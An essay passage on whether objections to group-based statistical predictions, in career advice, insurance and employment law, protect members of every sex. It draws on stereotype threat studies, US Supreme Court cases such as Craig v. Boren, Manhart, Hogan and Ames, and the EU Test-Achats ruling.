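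The objection also no longer applies when the prediction leads to help. If the counsellor responds to the 20% figure by arranging tutoring that works, the prediction is self-defeating and the counsellor's influence benefits the women. Hellman's principle does not count against the tutoring, which adds no harm, and Eidelson's view supports the tutoring because it weakens the pattern. A woman who does not need a tutor may still resent being offered one because of her gender. The counsellor could avoid this by offering tutoring to every student with a weak test result, although that would miss women who passed the test but were likely to drop out for other reasons.

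## Whether the objection protects members of every group

Suppose the counsellor's college also has a nursing course. Of the students who enrol, 60% of the women finish but only 20% of the men, so the counsellor discourages men from taking it. This advice raises three separate questions, although people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all: whether it can lower men's completion rate, whether it wrongs them and whether the law forbids it. The loop could affect men as strongly as women even if men had a weaker moral complaint. The law could protect men whatever philosophers conclude about that complaint.

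### Telling children that boys do worse

Coate and Loury's model applies to men as much as to women. It predicts that if hospitals expected few men to be qualified nurses, fewer men would train. Few experiments have tested whether men and boys respond to low expectations as strongly as other groups do.

*A Stereotype Threat Account of Boys' Academic Underachievement* (Hartley and Sutton, 2013) tested the idea in English primary schools. "Stereotype threat" is a fall in performance when people know others expect their group to do badly. In the first of three studies, children aged 4 to 10 heard short descriptions of good and bad pupils and pointed to the silhouette of a boy or a girl to show whom each was about. Girls of every age mostly thought girls were the better pupils. Boys in the first years of school were fairly evenly split, but from about age seven most agreed with the girls.

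In the second study, 162 children aged 7 and 8 took a short test of reading, writing and mathematics. The researchers told one group beforehand that girls do better on the test than boys, and told the other group nothing about gender. The table shows the average results in standardised units, where zero is roughly the average for all the children.

| | Heard that boys do worse | Heard nothing about gender |
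|---|---|---|
| Boys | −0.44 | 0.15 |
| Girls | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The message lowered the boys' scores by 0.59 units, or about 0.85 standard deviations, and left the girls' scores unchanged. In the third study, children aged 6 to 9 heard that boys and girls were expected to do equally well. This raised the boys' scores and again made no difference to the girls'.

The effect in the second study is suspiciously large, with a correlation of about 0.4, whereas Jussim and Harber put the usual effect of a teacher's expectation at 0.1 to 0.2. The experimenter who gave the message also supervised the test and read questions aloud to children who needed help, so she may have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. In addition, the boys who heard no message did as well as the girls, but they should have been behind if the stereotype were already holding back boys of this age in everyday school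 life.

Later research on stereotype threat adds to these doubts. In 2015 Paulette Flore and Jelte Wicherts combined earlier studies of girls and found a small average effect, along with signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. In 2018 they and Joris Mulder reported a study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school pupils, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. Telling the pupils about gender differences in mathematics had no measurable effect on girls' scores. However, a small study reported by Pansu and colleagues in 2016 found that French boys read worse when they thought a test measured their reading ability.

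The Dutch study tested the same theory as Hartley and Sutton's experiment on a much larger sample, but it does not refute their finding about English boys. Their experiment is therefore a reason to think that low expectations can harm boys, though it gives a poor estimate of how much harm they do.

Field studies suggest that the harm may be smaller for boys than for some other groups. Carlana found that literature teachers' stereotypes had no measurable effect on boys' reading, and Jussim, Eccles and Madon found that teachers' expectations had the largest effects on African American and poorer pupils. Men are stereotyped too, for example by chatbots that steer them towards the role of breadwinner, but nobody has measured whether men follow that advice.

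### The case for protecting everyone

Symmetrical protection is a rule against group-based treatment that covers every group on the same terms. One argument for it is that a narrower rule would itself depend on judging people by their group. If only women could object to the counsellor's use of statistics, a surgeon's daughter could complain about the engineering advice, but a cleaner's son could not complain about the nursing advice. She would count as disadvantaged and he as advantaged because of averages for their sex. Anyone who thinks it unfair to judge her by such an average has to explain why it is fair to judge him that way.

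The other main argument is that stereotypes about men and women often come in pairs. Suppose the college has 100 places in nursing and 100 in engineering, and 100 men and 100 women fill them all. If the counsellor persuades ten men to leave nursing for engineering, ten women have to move the other way. Real labour markets are more flexible, but the same thing can happen within a family.

Suppose 100 couples each need one parent to stay at home for three months. If employers treated mothers and fathers alike, half of the parents at home might be fathers. If employers refuse leave to fathers, all 100 will be mothers. The mothers' employers will correctly expect women to take leave, and may hesitate to promote them. The fathers' employers will see no men taking leave, and will keep treating men's requests for it as odd. A law that protected only women could stop their employers from acting on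 the expectation, but it would not stop employers from refusing leave to fathers, which keeps the expectation accurate.

Not every stereotype has this structure. If people think young men drive badly, young women aren't harmed and may get cheaper insurance. So the argument from pairs is strong for care work and parental leave, but it doesn't by itself justify symmetrical protection everywhere.

### The case for giving priority to disadvantaged groups

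Some people think the harm comes less from any single generalisation than from the cumulative effect of many. Suppose each unfavourable generalisation costs a person 3% of their earnings. If a member of one group faces one such generalisation in an important decision, and a member of another group faces one in each of eight, the first loses 3% and the second about 22%, although each decision, taken alone, looks equally unfair. A rule that treats every decision alike does not account for this difference.

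Hellman's and Eidelson's objections may not protect members of every group, since hers depends on an earlier injustice and his on a wider pattern of inequality. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (2020), Hellman proposes that courts should presume against using sex as a predictor when earlier injustice probably explains why it is predictive. This presumption would protect men only when such an injustice probably explains the statistic about them.

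In *What's the Point of Parity*, Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticises neutral rules more generally. The essay discusses the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, whose plaintiffs defined discrimination as a difference in the chance of admission between applicants of different races with the same credentials. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this definition leaves out the social facts that make race matter, and that under it universities will count as discriminating whenever the groups are socially and materially unequal. For example, if one group earned its marks in much worse schools, a university that gives credit for this will admit that group's members at a higher rate than other applicants with the same marks.

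These arguments support giving priority to people who face accumulated disadvantage, but not always to the same sex. Hartley and Sutton cite an international survey of 15-year-olds in which girls were ahead in reading in every participating country, by an average of 39 points, or about a year's progress. Boys were ahead in mathematics by 12 points. Given these figures, someone who cares about accumulated disadvantage might protect boys from low expectations in reading and women from low expectations in engineering.

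Men who want to become nurses are a harder case. Men are a small minority of nurses, but a man whom the counsellor discourages from nursing may have other well-paid work open to him. On the priority view, his complaint is weaker than that of a woman whom the counsellor discourages from engineering, unless he too has few alternatives.

### Young men's car insurance

The two views differ most clearly over car insurance. In 2009 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers described a teenage boy whose insurer charged him three times as much as his sister, although he hardly drove and she was reckless. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2009) saw no sexism in this. She replied that insurers have to rely on generalisations about groups, that this one was statistically sound, and that the boy was unlucky to be an exception.

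Insurance cannot work without generalisations, but that doesn't mean insurers need to generalise by gender. Annual mileage, or a device that records speed and braking, would distinguish the boy from his sister, whereas gender leads insurers to misjudge both.

A defender of priority can add that a high premium does not make young men drive worse. If the premium rises after an accident, it even gives them a reason to drive carefully. There is no obvious outcome loop like the one that worries critics of career advice. The extra cost also shrinks as the driver gets older.

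A weaker loop is still possible, because the price affects who buys insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 100 young men. Half are careful and cost it £600 a year each in claims, and half are reckless and cost it £1,400, so it charges them all £1,000. If 20 of the careful ones give up driving because of the price, the average cost of the remaining 80 rises to £1,100. Young men now look riskier in the insurer's figures, although none of those still driving has changed how he drives. The premium goes up, and more careful drivers may leave.

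Banning prices based on sex also makes some people pay more. If young women cost insurers £600 on average and young men £1,000, and there are equal numbers of each, a single price would be £800. Women would pay £200 more and men £200 less. Someone who gives priority to disadvantaged groups may object that this leaves women worse off, while a supporter of symmetrical protection will accept it so that a careful man is not charged for other men's accidents. That supporter must also accept the same rule when it helps women, as it does with pensions.

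### How people judge the same act

In *People Judge Discrimination Against Women More Harshly Than Discrimination Against Men*, Feess, Feld and Noy (2021) asked ordinary people to judge hiring discrimination against each sex. Their main sample of 478 American adults matched the population in age, sex, race, education and politics. Each read about a manager who knew that one applicant was slightly better qualified but hired the other. In one version the manager passed over a woman for a man, and in the other a man for a woman. Respondents rated each decision on a scale from 0 (very morally wrong) to 100 (very morally right).

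Respondents judged discrimination against the woman more harshly by an average of 5.5 points. When Feess and colleagues used only the version that each person saw first, the difference was 11.8 points. A second sample of 1,169 people recruited online gave similar results. The smaller gap within each person's answers suggests that some respondents felt a difference but tried to be consistent once they had seen both cases.

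The respondents might have assumed that the woman had worked harder or had faced discrimination before. To test this, the researchers told some of them that the industry had no gender discrimination and that both applicants had worked equally hard and would suffer equally from losing the job. This made no meaningful difference in the main sample. In the online sample, it reduced the gap among people who had initially favoured women, but did not remove it. If respondents accepted what they were told, a belief about past disadvantage therefore explains at most part of the result.

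The survey shows that many people apply the objection differently to different groups, but not that they are right to do so. It also concerned managers who knew that the applicant they rejected was better. A counsellor who relies on a base rate doesn't have that kind of knowledge about the individual, and people might judge that case differently.

Feess and colleagues also describe research in which people worried more about the shortage of women in science and engineering than about the shortage of men in health care and early education, partly because they believed men are not interested in such work. That belief may be accurate, but it would look just as accurate if earlier advice had discouraged men's interest.

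### Beer, arrests and young men

American courts have been more even-handed than the respondents in this survey. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that disadvantaged young men. Women could buy weak beer at 18, but men had to wait until 21, and the state defended the law as a traffic safety measure. The Court held that a legal distinction between the sexes must serve an important purpose and be substantially related to achieving that purpose.

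The state's best evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Although the men's rate was 11 times as high, the Court called the fit between being male and drink-driving "unduly tenuous", because the law restricted all young men when police had arrested so few of them for the offence.

In a footnote, the justices also questioned the arrest figures. They suspected that police arrested "reckless" young men but that young women who had been drinking were "chivalrously escorted home". If they were right, the figures came partly from a record loop. A roadside survey of drivers under 20 in Oklahoma City, which depended less on police discretion, found much smaller differences.

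| Measure | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested for drink-driving, ages 18 to 20 | 2% | 0.18% | 11 |
| Drank in the past two hours, drivers under 20 | 16.5% | 11.4% | 1.4 |
| Alcohol in the blood, drivers under 20 | 14.6% | 11.5% | 1.3 |

The survey does not prove that police were biased. Young men also drove more, making up 78% of the drivers under 20. Allowing for this, about 4.5 times as many young men as young women were on the road with alcohol in their blood. The rest of the difference in arrests could reflect lenient treatment of women, but could also reflect heavier drinking by men, because the survey counted drivers with even a trace of alcohol.

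In another footnote, the Court gave a strong argument for protecting members of every group. It observed that if statistics alone decided who could buy alcohol, they might support a rule that let only Black teenagers drink. A national study had classed 15.2% of Black teenagers as moderate or heavy drinkers, compared with 25.3% of white teenagers. Few people would think the survey's accuracy justified such a law.

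### A true generalisation about women

Oklahoma's law rested on weak evidence, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statistic that nobody disputed. Women live longer on average, so the department's pension fund paid more to a typical retired woman than to a typical retired man. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than men from their wages.

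The Court ruled that this broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans sex discrimination in employment. It held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating an individual worse if it does not apply to that individual. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing back for it.

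The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. With 10,000 men and 2,000 women on equal pay, a single rate that raised the same total would increase men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by about 11%. The Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies, since healthy workers pay for the medical care of unhealthy ones and unmarried workers pay for the pensions of married ones. It thought only habit made the subsidy between the sexes seem less fair than these.

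The justices also pointed out that men smoked more than women, which might explain a significant part of the difference in lifespan. Tables of death rates by sex can therefore make the effects of habits such as smoking look like biological differences between men and women.

Under the ruling, an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where a woman might get less per month than a man. The ruling also did not stop car insurers from charging young men more, because Title VII applies to employers.

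### Men in nursing and men who take leave

Joe Hogan, a nursing supervisor in Columbus, Mississippi, wanted to study for a degree at the state nursing school there, which admitted only women. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the school had to admit him. The majority said a policy that discriminates against men gets no less scrutiny than one that discriminates against women.

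Mississippi argued that the school compensated women for past discrimination. The Court accepted that a state may sometimes favour one sex for this reason, but only if members of that sex suffer a disadvantage related to the policy. It had earlier upheld a pension rule that let women leave out more low-earning years than men, because employers had unfairly held down women's pay. Women had no such disadvantage in nursing, since they had earned 94% of Mississippi's nursing degrees in the year before the school's first class. American constitutional law therefore applied the same test to both sexes, but a history of disadvantage could still affect the result.

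The majority concluded that keeping men out made the idea of nursing as women's work "a self-fulfilling prophecy". It also cited officials of the American Nurses Association, who said that excluding men had lowered nurses' wages. If so, the policy harmed the women it was said to help, as one would expect from the argument from paired stereotypes.

The prophecy was a plausible inference, but the majority did not measure it: they gave figures for women's share of nursing but none for how many men the school had deterred. Justice Powell objected in dissent that two other public universities in the state taught nursing to men, and that the women's college only gave women an extra choice. But those universities were 147 and 178 miles from Columbus, a serious obstacle for someone with a full-time job.

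The reasoning later helped women. According to the syllabus of *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court cited Hogan's case when it ordered the Virginia Military Institute to admit women, and it compared the prediction that they would ruin the institute to other "self-fulfilling" prophecies. Hogan, a man, had won his case, and that precedent would have been less likely to help women if the law had protected only one sex.

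The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the paired stereotypes more directly in *Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs* (2003). Nevada had dismissed Hibbs, a state employee, in a dispute over leave to care for his sick wife. The Court held that state employees could sue for damages under the federal family leave law, because Congress had passed it to combat sex discrimination.

The opinion, as quoted in Workplace Fairness' *Supreme Court Upholds FMLA Cases Against States*, describes how employers saw the family as women's business and often denied men leave. This created a "self-fulfilling cycle of discrimination" that pushed women into caring for the family and confirmed employers' doubts about women's commitment to work. This matches the example of the 100 couples. The remedy was leave for everyone because a benefit that only women used would have given employers another reason to avoid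 hiring them.

### The same burden of proof for majorities

Some lower courts nevertheless made it harder for members of majority groups to win. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that the Ohio Department of Youth Services had passed her over for a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and given her job to a gay man. Scace explains in *Supreme Court Rejects Higher Bar to Prove Majority-Group Discrimination* that the regional appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was one of the unusual ones that discriminate against the majority.

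Judges assumed that discrimination against majorities was rare, so they required more evidence from each person who reported it. This requirement was itself based on a generalisation about groups. The assumption may be accurate, but a court that applies it will find fewer such cases, and its record will seem to confirm that they are rare.

In June 2025 all nine justices rejected the requirement as inconsistent with Title VII, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had given every individual the same protection, whether or not they belonged to a minority. Courts in 20 states and the District of Columbia had been applying the requirement, CBS News reported. The justices did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, and sent her case back to the lower courts.

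### Insurance in the European Union

A European directive banned insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. In 2011 the European Court of Justice found that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

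The decision covered both men and women, so it applied to a young man's car insurance as well as a woman's pension policy. Haslanger's defence of sound statistics would not have preserved the exception, because the directive already required the statistics to be accurate. Insurers could still use other risk factors, such as mileage or type of car. If men on average drive further or choose faster cars, their average premiums can stay higher, but a man who drives little no longer pays more because he is male.

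### Age, disability and the design of the law

American employment law treats race and sex symmetrically, protecting members of every group, but the federal law on age covers only workers over 40, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects only disabled people. Schoenbaum (2016), in *The Case for Symmetry in Antidiscrimination Law*, illustrates the difference with a factory that hired a deaf man, the brother of Senator Tom Harkin. He worked so well amid the noise that the employer was inclined to prefer deaf workers in future. A hearing applicant could not have sued over that preference, whereas a man could sue an airline that preferred women as flight attendants because it thought they were better at reassuring passengers.

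People usually defend symmetrical laws on the ground that the state should never classify anyone by race or sex. Schoenbaum argues that such laws also do more for disadvantaged groups:

- If only one group can sue, employers may see its members as more expensive to hire and avoid them.
- A man who challenges the belief that fathers don't look after children also weakens the belief that mothers should.
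- Groups that are advantaged overall can be at a disadvantage in particular places, as men are in caring jobs and young workers are when they seek promotion.
- Nobody has to prove that they belong to the protected group before a court will hear the case.
- A law that benefits everyone is likely to have wider political support.

The first of these points is the most relevant to feedback loops, because a law that discouraged employers from hiring a group could start a learning loop. How much this matters depends on how often people sue and how much employers worry about being sued.

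*Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy* (VerBruggen, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also favours equal protection for every racial group. VerBruggen accepts that a meaningful level of discrimination against Black Americans persists, but argues that discrimination against white and Asian Americans causes resentment and lawsuits. VerBruggen also shows that the law has protected groups less equally in practice than on paper. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court allowed an employer to reserve half the places on a training programme for Black workers.

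The main difficulty with strict symmetry is that a rule against all group-based treatment also forbids such programmes, which give extra help to whichever group is behind. The college could still tutor every nursing student with weak results, but that would not help men who leave because they feel isolated on a course taken mostly by women.

The argument for asymmetry is strongest for disability. Areheart (2017), in *The Symmetry Principle*, supports symmetrical protection as the default for traits such as sex and age, but makes an exception for disability and for several policies on race. An employer could hold anyone's age, and nearly anyone's sex, against them, but not everyone has a disability. Giving non-disabled people a matching right to sue could also leave disabled people worse off. For instance, an employer that reserved a few jobs for disabled applicants might face claims from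 all the non-disabled applicants it turned away.

Schoenbaum would also extend symmetrical protection to disability, and argues that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The example of the deaf worker gives this some support, since a belief that deaf people suit noisy factories could keep them in such jobs and out of offices. But a deaf applicant whom an office rejects because of that belief can already sue under existing law. Symmetry would add a claim for the hearing applicant whom the factory rejected, and that claim would help deaf people only if it weakened the belief that they belong in factories.
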